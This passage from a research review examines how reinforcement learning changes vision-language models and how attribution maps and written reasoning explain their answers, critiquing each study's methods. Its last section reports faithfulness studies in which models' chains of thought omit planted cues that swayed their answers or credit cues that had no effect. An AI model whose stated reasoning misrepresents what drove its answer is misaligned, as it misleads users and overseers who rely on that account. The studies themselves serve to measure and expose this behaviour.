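The researchers emphasise the hybrids with middle and late layers from the later checkpoint, which improved on both alignment and reasoning in every recipe. They conclude that reinforcement learning refines these layers in a way that can be transferred. The gains do transfer, but the evidence that they come specifically from the middle and late layers is weak. Hybrids with the early and middle layers never scored worse on either measure, and their average gains were almost the same (4.7 points on alignment and 2.3 on reasoning, against 4.0 and 2.7).

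Every hybrid that received the new middle layers improved on alignment, which suggests that the middle layers matter more than the late ones. But the late layers alone also raised alignment in all three recipes. MMR1's early layers raised reasoning by 19 points, which is the oddest result because those layers should matter least for mathematics and the same model gained only two points when it received all the layers. The scores are probably very noisy, or layers from different checkpoints interact in ways that a division into three regions can't capture.

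### Freezing layers during training

A transplant shows whether finished changes work in another model. To find out whether reinforcement learning needs to change a region at all, Li and colleagues repeated the training on OpenMMReasoner with one region frozen at a time. The last column averages accuracy on three benchmarks, MathVista, MathVision and MathVerse:

| Training | Vision | Alignment | Reasoning | Benchmarks |
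|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 34 | 21 | 26 | 34.0 |
| Reinforcement, all layers | 33 | 29 | 34 | 33.3 |
| Early layers frozen | 35 | 31 | 36 | 34.6 |
| Middle layers frozen | 25 | 29 | 38 | 32.6 |
| Late layers frozen | 30 | 27 | 34 | 33.2 |

The reported scores contradict the researchers' conclusion that freezing the late layers eliminates the gains. With those layers frozen, alignment still rose from 21 to 27, compared with 29 after full training, and reasoning rose just as much as in full training. Freezing the middle layers left alignment at 29 and gave the best reasoning score. Only vision fell, from 34 to 25. On the three benchmarks, full reinforcement learning did not raise the average score, so there was no average gain for freezing to eliminate. Scores rose on MathVista and MathVerse but fell from 18.4% to 14.1% on MathVision.

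The result supports the claim that the early layers needn't change, since the model did slightly better when they stayed frozen. Apart from that, reinforcement learning seems able to reach similar scores by changing different layers.

Even this reading is provisional. The supervised checkpoint scores 34, 21 and 26 in this experiment but 47, 55 and 78 in the transplant experiment, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The frozen runs also used one question per batch to save memory. If the full-training figures come from the released model, which the paper lists under the original recipe, freezing wasn't the only difference between the runs.

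### Seeing better after learning to play

*RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* concerns models that act over several turns. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO in four environments:

- FrozenLake, where the model crosses a grid without falling into holes
- EzPoints, where it combines two numbered cards to make 12
- Sokoban, where it pushes boxes onto targets
- Navigation, where it searches simulated 3D rooms for an object

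The success rate rose from 15.62% to 78.13% in FrozenLake, from 1.56% to 81.25% in EzPoints and from 13.47% to 80.35% in Sokoban, with a similar improvement in Navigation. Because better choices of action could explain all of these gains, the researchers also showed the model still images and asked how many holes or boxes there were, which number was on a circled card, or which object was straight ahead. Accuracy on these questions rose by up to about 11 points, although training had never rewarded answering them.

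Supervised fine-tuning on 2,400 expert games per environment did not improve performance on these questions. The researchers call the comparison data-matched, but in their basic set-up for reinforcement learning, the model played from each of 2,400 starting positions eight times, for 19,200 games. The supervised training also used a learning rate ten times as high, which could have damaged abilities that the expert games didn't exercise.

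To locate the improvement, the researchers trained nonlinear probes on the same questions at 11 points during reinforcement learning. Probe accuracy at the encoder stayed flat, between 65.56% and 68.89% in FrozenLake and between 20.71% and 23.57% in Sokoban. In the middle of the language model, it rose from 80.56% to 91.67% in FrozenLake and from 47.86% to 63.57% in Sokoban. Qwen3-VL-4B showed the same pattern in FrozenLake, where its accuracy at counting holes rose from 42.22% to 51.89%.

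The rise in probe accuracy in the language model is good evidence that it came to represent the answers more clearly, but the flat accuracy in the encoder is weaker evidence that the encoder stayed the same. In Sokoban, the encoder probe found the number of boxes less than half as often as the probe in the untrained language model did, even though all of the language model's information about the boxes comes from the encoder. A probe that misses so much of the available information could easily miss an improvement in it. In EzPoints, the encoder probe was already at 98–100%, so it had almost no room to improve. The paper doesn't state whether the encoder was trainable during reinforcement learning, and if it was frozen, its probe accuracy had to stay flat.

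### How much can a small shift in attention explain?

The researchers attribute part of the improvement to greater attention to the image. They measured relative attention per token, which divides the average attention that one kind of token receives by the average for all tokens:

$$R_{\text{image}} = \frac{\text{mean attention per visual token}}{\text{mean attention per token}}$$

A value of 1 means that visual tokens receive exactly their share. During training, the value rose from 0.3397 to 0.3578 for visual tokens and fell from 2.6979 to 2.6600 for text tokens.

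These figures allow a rough estimate of the total shift. If visual tokens make up a fraction $v$ of the input, the two values must average to 1:

$$0.3397\,v + 2.6979\,(1 - v) = 1$$

This gives $v \approx 0.72$, so the image received about $0.72 \times 0.34$, or 24.5%, of all attention before training. The same calculation gives 25.8% afterwards, so reinforcement learning increased the image's share by only about 1.3 percentage points.

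To test whether extra attention can improve answers, the researchers added a constant $\lambda$ to the attention scores of all visual tokens in the second half of the language model, without changing any weights. This multiplies the weight of each visual token by $e^{\lambda}$ before the weights are rescaled to add up to one. The constant applies wherever a later token attends to the image, so it strengthens both the direct route to the answer and the route through the question. Accuracy before any reinforcement learning changed as follows:

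| Environment | No bias | Bias towards image | Bias towards text |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 28.89% | 33.89% | 23.33% |
| EzPoints | 82.22% | 83.33% | 77.78% |
| Sokoban | 25.00% | 27.86% | 24.29% |
| Navigation | 78.75% | 80.50% | 78.75% |

Biasing attention toward the image helped a little in every environment, while biasing it toward the text never helped. Some of the gains come from small test sets. The image bias produced a net gain of nine correct answers on FrozenLake's 180 test images, two on EzPoints' 180 and four on Sokoban's 140.

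The experiment shows that attention can affect these answers, but the bias changes attention much more than the shift it is meant to imitate. The smallest nonzero strength tested, 0.25, would raise an image's share of attention from 24.5% to about 29%. In a variant that trained the bias on labelled questions, relative attention to the image in Sokoban rose from 0.411 to 0.632, about 12 times the change reported for reinforcement learning.

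The bias also still helped after reinforcement learning. In FrozenLake, the fixed version added 3.9 to 7.8 points at various stages of training. If reinforcement learning had improved the answers mainly by correcting the amount of attention, the bias should have had less left to correct.

An average could hide larger shifts in a few attention heads, or a shift in attention from irrelevant patches to relevant ones that leaves the total almost unchanged. The language model may also have learned to make better use of the information it already collected. A more direct test would be to force the trained model's attention to the image back to its level before reinforcement learning and measure how much of the gain disappears.

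### Evidence that the encoder improves too

Song, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about the encoder. They joined SigLIP 2 encoders to Qwen2.5 language models and trained all parts together on 3.2 million examples. They then continued in two ways on the same 20,000 questions, again with every part trainable. One version used supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answer to each question. The other used direct preference optimization (DPO), which also uses a rejected answer:

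$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^{c})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{c})} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^{r})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{r})}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model gives an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a fixed reference model, and $y^c$ and $y^r$ are the chosen and rejected answers. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference. Training lowers the loss by making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Song and colleagues count DPO as reinforcement learning, although the model learns from ready-made pairs of answers instead of generating its own.

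With one of the encoders, the DPO version scored 4.2 points higher on text and charts and 2.4 points higher on vision-centric tasks. On knowledge questions, the advantage could be as small as 0.3 points. DPO with 3,000 examples scored 60.4%, compared with 59.5% for supervised fine-tuning with 40,000.

The researchers then detached the encoders and probed them separately. Linear probes classified ImageNet photographs 1.8 to 2.0 points more accurately with the encoders trained by DPO. Probes that labelled image patches also did better, by 1.1 points with a CLIP encoder. One possible reason is that the two answers in a DPO training pair may differ only in a visual detail, such as whether the curtains are white or patterned. When the researchers traced the training signal back to the image, DPO's signal was more concentrated on the regions relevant to the question.

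They repeated the comparison using GRPO and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the same algorithm and model as in the agent experiments:

| Training | 16 visual benchmarks | ImageNet probe | Patch-labelling probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 62.8 | 52.01 | 33.71 |
| GRPO | 65.9 | 53.94 | 35.54 |

The comparison lacks a score from before either kind of training. If supervised fine-tuning had lowered the ImageNet score by two points and GRPO had left it unchanged, the table would look the same. The table therefore shows that the encoder is better after GRPO than after supervised fine-tuning, but not that GRPO improved it.

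Another experiment does include the original encoders. Song and colleagues trained each one with a language model, froze it, attached it to a fresh language model and compared the average benchmark scores:

| Encoder | Original | After supervised training | After training that ends in DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, 400 million parameters | 50.9 | 52.2 | 53.2 |
| SigLIP 2, 400 million | 52.4 | 54.6 | 55.6 |
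| SigLIP 2, 1 billion | 53.9 | 55.4 | 56.7 |

Here the encoders clearly improved, and the smaller SigLIP 2 outperformed the original version of the larger one. But more than half of each gain came with supervised training, and ending in DPO added only 1.0 to 1.3 points. DPO also had the advantage of training on a wrong answer beside every right one. Song and colleagues suggest adding some negative examples to supervised training to make the comparison fairer.

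A model can also score higher without a better encoder. Song and colleagues compared a supervised version of LLaVA-1.0-7B with one trained with PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, in a codebase that they list as keeping the encoder frozen. The PPO version scored 3.2 points higher on text and charts. Its training also used a separate reward model, so the algorithm may not account for the whole gain, but the gain must have come from outside the encoder.

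### How both findings could be true

The studies differ in ways that could produce the disagreement:

| | Li and colleagues | *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | GRPO | GRPO over several turns | Mostly DPO, also GRPO and PPO |
| Training tasks | Mathematics and visual problems | Games and navigation | Preferred and rejected answers; drawing boxes around objects (GRPO) |
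| Was the encoder trainable? | Not tested separately | Not stated | Yes with DPO and GRPO |
| Main comparison | The supervised checkpoint before it | The model before training | The same model after supervised training |
| Test of the encoder | None | Counting and naming, on small test sets | ImageNet and patch labels |

The different baselines alone may explain why the results differ. An encoder that barely changes during reinforcement learning would show little improvement over its own starting point, but would still do better than a version that supervised fine-tuning had made worse. The FrozenLake and Sokoban tests could also be too small to reveal a real change. An improvement of 1.9 points, as on ImageNet, would amount to about three pictures in either test, and the encoder probes fluctuated by at least that much anyway.

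The rewards may matter as well. A model trained to draw a box around an object gets a reward that depends directly on where the object is. In FrozenLake, the model gets one point at the end for reaching the goal, a reward that carries little information about any particular part of the picture. Song and colleagues also ran GRPO for 1,500 steps, ten times as long as the training on games.

Applying the transplant method to the encoder could settle much of this. Researchers would swap the encoders between the models from before and after reinforcement learning, then run the visual tests on the two original models and the two hybrids. For now, the evidence is stronger for changes in the language model, which appear when researchers compare each model with its own earlier state. The encoder may also improve when it is trainable and the reward depends on visual detail, but the gains look modest.

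### Describing what fine-tuning changes

Scores and probes can detect only changes that researchers thought to test for. In *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*, Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues instead described the effects of supervised fine-tuning in words. They fine-tuned LLaVA on captions that emphasised places, colours or sentiments. For a word such as "bus", they collected the model's internal vectors from many images whose captions contained the word and grouped similar vectors into 20 clusters. They treated each cluster's average as a concept and found the words closest to it using the language model's output matrix, as LogitLens does.

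After fine-tuning on places, some concepts for "bus" changed only gradually, such as one associated with "Street". Others changed so much that few of their original words remained, and words such as "District" and "Crossing" appeared in newly emerging concepts. The researchers then tried to predict the new concepts by shifting each old one by the average change in its images' vectors:

$$u' = u + \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{m \in A} (b_m - a_m)$$

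Here $u$ is the old concept, $A$ is the set of images in its cluster, and $a_m$ and $b_m$ are the vectors for image $m$ before and after fine-tuning. Most shifted concepts shared more words with their fine-tuned counterparts than the original concepts did. Prediction worked better when the vectors for the images in a cluster had all moved in a similar direction (correlation 0.65 for colours).

Khayatan and colleagues take this to mean that a simple shift of the original model's concepts is enough to recover the new ones. The formula makes this less surprising, because $u$ is the average of the $a_m$, so the two cancel and $u'$ is the average of the fine-tuned vectors for the same images. The test therefore measures whether fine-tuning keeps the same images grouped together, and computing the shift requires a model that has already been fine-tuned.

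A separate experiment avoids this problem by using only the original model. The researchers subtracted the average vector for a random set of captions from the average for captions that mentioned colours, and added the difference to the model's last layer while it described new photographs. The number of captions that mentioned colours rose from 1,309 to 2,561. The added vector was the same for every photograph, so it could not specify which colour to name. To get the colours right, the model would have to use information it had already extracted from the image but had left out of its captions.

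## Showing which image regions and words produced an answer

A caption can name the right colour even if the model never detected it, because "yellow" is a safe guess for a school bus. Input attribution is meant to distinguish such guesses from observations by tracing each generated word to the image regions and earlier words that produced it. The image regions are usually shown as a heat map over the picture.

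### Why a sentence is harder to explain than a label

An image classifier assigns one label to an image, so a single map can explain its output. A vision-language model generates each token from the image, the prompt and the earlier tokens, so explaining a twenty-word caption takes at least twenty maps. Each map explains its word only in the context of the words before it.

Some words in a caption barely depend on the image. *FG-TRACER* (Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues, 2026) measured how much less likely the words in three models' captions became when the text could not attend to the image. In LLaVA-1.5's captions, "near" became 55% less likely and "of" only 2.5%. "Food" became only 1.25% less likely, although food is visible, because the model usually writes it after "a plate of" or "a bowl of". A heat map for "of" still has a brightest spot, so a method that produces heat maps also has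 to measure whether the word depended on the image at all.

Cafagna, Rojas-Barahona and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Vision and Language Generative Models with Semantic Visual Priors*, explain the whole caption instead. They hide parts of the image, have the model write a new caption and measure how much its meaning differs from the original's, using the cosine distance between the two captions' vectors. This produces one map for the whole caption, but the map can't show which region led to which word.

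### Attention, gradients and removal

The maps that take the least compute show how much attention a word's position gives to each visual token. They show where the position collects information but not what the model does with it. They can also miss image information that reaches the answer through the question's tokens. Salazar and colleagues found that answers about spatial relations usually depend on this route, so a map of the last position's attention to the image would leave out most of what mattered.

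Gradient maps show how much an output word's probability would respond to a tiny change in each pixel or internal vector. If that probability is already near 1, a tiny change may barely affect it, even if removing the object from the image would make the word very unlikely. Computing gradients also takes a lot of memory. Other methods apply LogitLens to each visual token and map the word's score. Like other lens methods, these show what a token resembles, which may differ from what the model used.

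Removal methods hide regions and rerun the model, so they measure an actual effect on the output. Their main difficulty is the number of combinations. Cafagna and colleagues estimate Shapley values, which average a region's contribution over every possible combination of the other regions. With 12 regions there are $2^{12}$ = 4,096 combinations, and with 64 there are about 18 quintillion. Cafagna and colleagues therefore use few regions and take their shapes from the vision encoder's features, so that each region is more likely to cover one object.

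### EAGLE: what suffices and what is indispensable

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, reduce the cost by searching for a good order of regions instead of trying every combination. Their method, EAGLE, divides the image into about 64 regions of similar colour. The user chooses one or more generated tokens to explain, and EAGLE gives every set of regions $S$ a score:

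$$F(S) = \sum_i p(y_i \mid S) + \sum_i \big(1 - p(y_i \mid V \setminus S)\big)$$

Here $p(y_i \mid S)$ is the probability of the chosen token $y_i$ when only the regions in $S$ are visible and the prompt and earlier words stay fixed. $V$ is the full set of regions, and $V \setminus S$ is what remains after removing $S$. The first sum is high if the regions in $S$ are enough to produce the chosen tokens. The second is high if the tokens become unlikely without those regions.

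The search is greedy, meaning that at each step it adds whichever region raises the score most. For 64 regions it tries 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 sets, and each set requires the probabilities for two versions of the image. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that EAGLE is slow. But it needs no gradients, so on Qwen2.5-VL-7B it used 17.7 GB of memory for captions, compared with 96.9 GB for IGOS++, a gradient method.

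Suppose a model has written "dog" about a photograph with four regions. The invented probabilities of the word are:

| Region | Only this region visible | Everything else visible | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20 |
| Dog's body | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55 |
| Grass | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 |
| Sky | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 |

EAGLE selects the head, then tries each pair that includes it. The head and body together give the word a probability of 0.85, while the grass and sky alone give it 0.10, so this pair scores 0.85 + (1 − 0.10) = 1.75. The head and grass would score only 1.30, and the head and sky 1.20, so the body comes second. Adding the grass next raises the score to 1.90, and then adding the sky lowers it to 1.85.

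To colour the map, EAGLE gives the first region a value of 0 and sets each later region's value below the previous one by the amount the score changed. It then rescales the values, which here are 0, −0.55, −0.70 and −0.75. If only the head had changed the score, all four regions would get the same colour. The order of the regions is therefore safer to interpret than their shades.

### Image or language?

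EAGLE then estimates how much each word relied on the image. It follows the word's probability as the regions appear in order and adds up how far each value lies above the lowest one:

$$I = \sum_{r} \Big(p(y \mid \pi_{1:r}) - \min_{j}\, p(y \mid \pi_{1:j})\Big)$$

Here $\pi_{1:r}$ stands for the first $r$ regions. In the example, the probabilities of "dog" are 0.60, 0.85, 0.95 and 0.90, so $I$ = 0 + 0.25 + 0.35 + 0.30 = 0.90. For "of", they might be 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.98, so $I$ = 0.03. Chen and colleagues prefer this sum to comparing the full image with no image, because a word's probability can rise and then fall as more of the image appears.

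The formula can miss a word's dependence on the image because it excludes the blank image when finding the lowest value. If the head alone had raised "dog" from 0.05 to 0.95 and the probability had stayed there, the score would be zero, the same as for a word that doesn't depend on the image. Dividing the image into 64 regions makes this less likely, since one small region seldom contains enough of an object to determine the word.

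### Insertion and deletion tests

The standard tests of faithfulness also hide parts of the image. An insertion test starts with a blank or heavily altered image, restores regions from the most to the least important according to the map, and averages the word's probability over the steps. A deletion test removes regions from the full image in the same order and also averages the probability. A faithful map should give a high insertion score and a low deletion score. The order in the dog example scores (0.60 + 0.85 + 0.95 + 0.90) / 4 = 0.825 on insertion and (0.40 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 4 = 0.15 on deletion.

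Chen and colleagues compared EAGLE with two gradient methods, LLaVA-CAM and IGOS++, and with TAM, which uses LogitLens. For object words in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's captions, the results were as follows. The last column gives the share of maps whose highest point lay inside the named object's bounding box:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Highest point in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.417 | 0.477 | 21.8% |
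| IGOS++ | 0.482 | 0.348 | 67.3% |
| TAM | 0.577 | 0.317 | 53.7% |
| EAGLE | 0.811 | 0.213 | 77.9% |

EAGLE's lead on the insertion and deletion scores is unsurprising because its search optimises almost exactly what they measure. For a single word, the average of $F$ over the steps equals the insertion score plus one minus the deletion score. In the dog example, both sides of this equation are 1.675.

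An experiment with whole captions confirms the connection. With only the first half of the formula, EAGLE scored 0.698 on insertion and 0.525 on deletion. With only the second half, its insertion score fell to 0.618 and its deletion score improved to 0.461. The full formula scored 0.701 and 0.460, about as well on each test as the half that targets it. The results show that the search works, but they aren't independent evidence that it finds what the model uses on an ordinary image.

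A deeper problem is that a photograph with most of its regions missing is unlike anything in the model's training data, so a word may become less likely because the picture looks strange rather than because the evidence for it is hidden. A search over thousands of masked images could also find patches that raise a word's probability only when little else is visible. Comparing each result with the effect of hiding randomly chosen regions of the same size would help separate the loss of evidence from the general effect of masking.

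### Pointing at objects and correcting wrong answers

On the bounding-box test, which doesn't share EAGLE's formula, EAGLE placed its highest point inside the box for 78–81% of object words in all four models. The paper's headline gain over TAM is 36 points, but much of that comes from LLaVA-1.5, where TAM succeeded only 18% of the time. IGOS++ was at least as accurate as TAM in every model, and EAGLE led IGOS++ by about 11 to 23 points.

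Chen and colleagues also applied EAGLE to wrong answers on RePOPE, a relabelled version of the POPE benchmark, whose questions ask whether an object is present. They computed the map for the correct answer, then used it to choose which regions to remove until the model changed its answer. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this required removing 8.4% of the regions on average, compared with 47.7% using IGOS++, the best of the other methods. With removal limited to 10% of the regions, EAGLE corrected 77.5% of the errors and IGOS++ 37.5%. EAGLE corrected 74–80% in the other three models.

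Some of the removed regions are plausible causes of the errors. LLaVA-1.5 had reported a surfboard as a snowboard, and EAGLE highlighted the surfboard. InternVL3.5 had missed a spoon partly hidden by a fork, and found it once the head of the fork was removed. Wrong answers may therefore come from misleading evidence in the image as well as from learned language patterns. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) supports this for properties such as colour and material. Across 10,791 cases in which the property was absent, the visual signal predicted false "yes" answers much better than the language signal did.

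The high correction rate is weaker evidence, because EAGLE is given the right answer and searches for a mask that favours it. On a yes/no question, any mask that changes the original answer counts as a correction. To find out how often this happens, researchers could run the same search on questions the model answered correctly, with the wrong answer as the target. If removing 10% of the regions changed those answers just as easily, the masks would mainly show how fragile the answers are. The method also can't correct errors in normal use, when nobody yet knows which answers are wrong.

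### Subtracting the influence of earlier words

EAGLE keeps the earlier words fixed, so hiding the dog doesn't remove "dog" from the beginning of the caption. LogitLens maps have a related problem, because the map for one word often shares bright areas with the maps for the words before it. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025) estimate the shared part and subtract it in *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (first titled *Explaining Multimodal LLMs via Intra-Modal Token Interactions*).

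Their method first makes maps of the image at three sizes and averages them. This reduces errors that depend on where the borders between patches happen to fall. It does the same for every earlier token, then combines those maps into a context map $C$:

$$C = \sum_{j<t} \alpha_j A_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{1 - r_j}{\sum_{k<t}(1 - r_k)}$$

$A_j$ is the map for earlier token $j$. The value $r_j$ measures how much the model's 50 likeliest words at that position overlap with those at the target word, giving more weight to the top of the list. Tokens with little overlap count more towards the context, on the assumption that their maps contain less evidence for the target. The method then subtracts as much of the context map as best fits the target's map $A_t$:

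$$R = A_t - \beta C, \qquad \beta = \frac{A_t \cdot C}{C \cdot C}$$

If three patches have target values (5, 2, 2) and context values (2, 2, 2), then $\beta$ = 18/12 = 1.5 and the remainder is (2, −1, −1). The method sets negative values to zero, which leaves only the first patch, and then smooths the map.

Liang and colleagues tested the maps by their overlap with objects that people had outlined. The object score divides the area that the map and the outline share by the area that either covers. The function-word score is the share of the image that stays below a brightness threshold for words such as "of". The last column combines the two, so a method must do well on both. For Qwen2-VL-2B's captions:

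| Map | Objects | Function words | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 8.20 | 92.87 | 15.07 |
| Gradients (Grad-CAM++) | 19.52 | 62.83 | 29.78 |
| LogitLens (TAM) | 27.37 | 68.44 | 39.10 |
| Liang and colleagues | 29.35 | 91.57 | 44.45 |

Most of the improvement over TAM comes from darker maps for function words, while the object score rises by only two points. For object words, the subtraction removes 83% of the brightness outside the object, but also 58% of the brightness inside it, some of which may be real evidence. In "a brown dog", both words depend on the same part of the picture, but the model's most likely words at the two positions probably differ, so the method would treat the map for "brown" as context. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction introduces a bias when the evidence for the target overlaps with the context.

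They also ran insertion and deletion tests across the full range of mask sizes. Their main figures are for hiding or restoring 10%, 20% and 30% of the image, because the effects of large masks can dominate beyond that. Replacing the 30% of the image that their map ranked highest made the word about 11 times less likely, compared with 9 times for TAM's map. Using small percentages helps the deletion test more than the insertion test, since an image with 30% restored is still 70% altered.

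### Following influence through a long answer

EAGLE and the correction for earlier words produce maps of the image. *FG-TRACER* instead measures how much a whole answer depends on the connection between two groups of tokens, such as the image and the text. Zhang and colleagues had applied attention knockout to short answers, and *FG-TRACER* extends it to captions and step-by-step explanations.

The probability of an answer with $L$ tokens is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small changes multiply. If blocking a connection makes each of 125 tokens 5% less likely, the whole answer becomes 99.8% less likely, since $0.95^{125} \approx 0.002$. Saporita and colleagues correct for this by taking the $L$-th root:

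$$\Delta = \frac{\hat{p}^{1/L} - p^{1/L}}{p^{1/L}}$$

Here $p$ and $\hat{p}$ are the answer's probabilities before and after blocking. In the example, $\Delta$ is now −5%. The correction makes long and short answers comparable, but it can hide the loss of a single important word. If blocking made one number in the 125-token answer 99% less likely and left the rest unchanged, $\Delta$ would be only −3.6%, even though the model would now rarely produce that number.

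The researchers used this measure to see when the image mattered in long answers. As all three models wrote captions, the position that produces the next word kept drawing directly on the image. On chart questions, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5-VL took the final answer almost entirely from text once the input included the model's written reasoning.

The results for single words are more surprising. Among frequent words, those that depended most on the image included "while", "another" and "setting" in Qwen2.5-VL's captions, and "examine" and "find" in its answers about charts. Saporita and colleagues conclude that words for relationships and steps in a procedure are strongly grounded in the image. But "examine" doesn't name anything in a chart. Such words often come where a sentence could continue in many ways, so almost any disturbance might make the original word less likely. The ranking also left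 out less frequent words, which may include most object names.

### Why human gaze is the wrong standard for faithfulness

Researchers can also compare maps with where people look. To build the *VISTA* dataset, Harshit and Tasdizen (2024) tracked volunteers' eyes while they described images aloud, then matched the gaze to the spoken words and kept the 508 best-aligned combinations of image, text and gaze map.

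They then compared the gaze maps with maps from nine models. The correlation ranged from −0.02 for ViLT, which matches images with text, to 0.31 for CLIPSeg, which outlines whatever a phrase describes. CLIP scored 0.13. None of these models generates text, so the results don't directly apply to vision-language models. Only one person viewed each image, so the study couldn't measure how closely two people's gaze maps agree, which would help in judging whether 0.31 is low.

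Even a perfect correlation with human gaze would show only that a map is plausible. Suppose a model writes "boat" because it has detected water. A faithful map would highlight the water and so match human gaze badly, while a map that always highlighted the named object would match well but hide the shortcut. CLIPSeg's lead is consistent with this concern, since its task is to mark what the text names. The same limitation applies to bounding boxes and outlines, including those used by Chen and colleagues and by Liang and colleagues.

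### Do the maps help people?

Gaze and deletion tests don't measure whether an explanation is useful to a person. *MultiViz* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested this by asking people to predict the answers of LXMERT, an older question-answering model, from visual explanations alone. When shown how much each part of the image and question mattered, people predicted 55.0% of the answers correctly. Adding highlights of the links between words and regions raised this to 65.0%. With everything in the MultiViz tool, including other examples that activated the same internal features, they reached 81.7%.

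This is a better test than asking whether people like an explanation, because the predictions can be wrong. But only three people took part in each condition, with 20 examples, and every condition included some explanation, so the study can't show how much the basic highlighting helped. Liang, Lyu and colleagues also cite a 2018 finding by Chandrasekaran and colleagues that explanations did not help people predict such models' answers or failures.

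*MultiViz* helped to find a fault in the image processing used with LXMERT. Users noticed that two of the five internal features most active on the model's errors concerned colour, especially blue. The model was right on only 5.5% of the questions where blue was either its answer or the correct one. The researchers then found that a widely used version of the image-processing code had swapped the red and blue channels. Users found the clue by comparing many examples of one feature, which isn't possible with a heat map for a single answer.

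Cafagna and colleagues asked 14 AI researchers to rate two kinds of map from 1 (best) to 5. Maps with regions taken from the encoder averaged 2.32 for satisfaction, and maps with square regions 2.51. Agreement between the raters was low, at 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ratings measure whether people felt they understood the model, and a misleading map could also give them that feeling.

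In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants relied less on a language model's wrong answers when its text explanations contained inconsistencies. An image map might provide a similar warning by highlighting a surfboard when the model reports a snowboard. But a map designed to look plausible could remove that warning by highlighting whatever most resembles the object in the answer.

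## Whether the model's own written reasoning explains its answer

Many vision-language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and users tend to read it as an account of how the model reached its conclusion. Unlike a heat map, this text is part of the computation. Each word becomes input for the words that follow, so the reasoning can affect the answer. But it can also omit something that affected the answer more, or describe an examination of the image that had no effect on the answer.

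### Planting a cue

To test whether the written reasoning omits a real cause of the answer, researchers need to know one, so they plant it. They take a question that the model answers correctly, add a cue that points to a wrong option, such as a written hint or a mark on the image, and ask again. If the model switches to the cued option, the cue probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it.

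Let $F_i$ be 1 if the answer to question $i$ follows the cue, and $A_i$ be 1 if the reasoning mentions it. For $N$ questions,

$$\text{following} = \frac{\sum_i F_i}{N}, \qquad \text{mention rate} = \frac{\sum_i F_i A_i}{\sum_i F_i}, \qquad \text{silent failures} = \frac{\sum_i F_i (1 - A_i)}{N}$$

Suppose a mark on the image misleads a model on 40 of 100 questions, and the reasoning mentions the mark in 10 of those 40. The mention rate is 25%, and silent failures, where the model is misled but its reasoning doesn't mention the mark, make up 30% of all questions. Suppose a written hint misleads the same model on 60 of the 100 questions, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 45 of those 60. The mention rate is higher, at 75%, and silent failures are lower, at 15%, even though the hint misled the model more often.

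*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) used 100 questions about which of two boxed objects is closer to the camera. The text cues were a hint, asterisks around one option and the order of the options. The image cues were a hint printed on the picture, a thicker box around one object and the objects' left-right positions. Each question had one version with a cue favouring the right answer and one with a cue favouring the wrong answer. The researchers analysed only cues that significantly changed a model's accuracy, and computed the mention rate from questions the model got right with the helpful cue and wrong with the misleading one. GPT-4.1 judged whether the reasoning relied on the cue, dismissed it or left it out, and only reliance counted as faithful.

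Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, such as QVQ and Gemini 2.5, acknowledged the cues far more often than other models, which almost never did. Even these models acknowledged image cues less often than text cues, and almost never cited the thickness of a box or an object's position. The researchers suspect that models cite whatever sounds like a reasonable basis for an answer. When telling water birds from land birds in photographs, twelve models acknowledged using the background at rates of 41% to 94%, but they almost never acknowledged using gender to judge hair colour in celebrity portraits.

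The background also affected Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers more than gender did. Its accuracy fell from 96% to 64% when the background contradicted the bird, but only from 91% to 88% when gender ran against the usual pattern. Gender probably decided few of its answers, so reasoning that didn't mention gender may often have explained the answer accurately.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tested eight open models by removing an object from the image instead of adding an artificial cue. The models' reasoning sometimes omitted the object even when its removal shifted the prediction strongly, and sometimes mentioned it when the shift was small.

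### Credit for cues that did nothing

A model's written reasoning can also credit a cue that had no effect on its answer. In *A Heart Means Recursion*, Tartaglini, Wu and colleagues (2026) added a coloured shape to a programming problem that could be solved by recursion (the program calls itself) or iteration (it repeats a loop). GPT-5.4 never chose recursion without an image and always chose it with a red heart. When a shape changed how often the model chose recursion, the model called the shape relevant in only 50.4% of its reasoning texts. Yet it claimed that the shape had determined its choice in 74.7% of the texts where the shape had no effect. The prompt included an instruction to look at the image, which may have encouraged such claims.

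For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71.5% of the reasoning texts dismissed shapes that the researchers counted as influential. This figure is less reliable because many of those dismissals may have been correct. Gemini chose recursion 40% of the time without an image, and the researchers counted a shape as influential if the rate in 20 sampled solutions differed from that by at least 10 percentage points. About half of the shapes would pass that threshold by chance.

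### More disclosure, more errors

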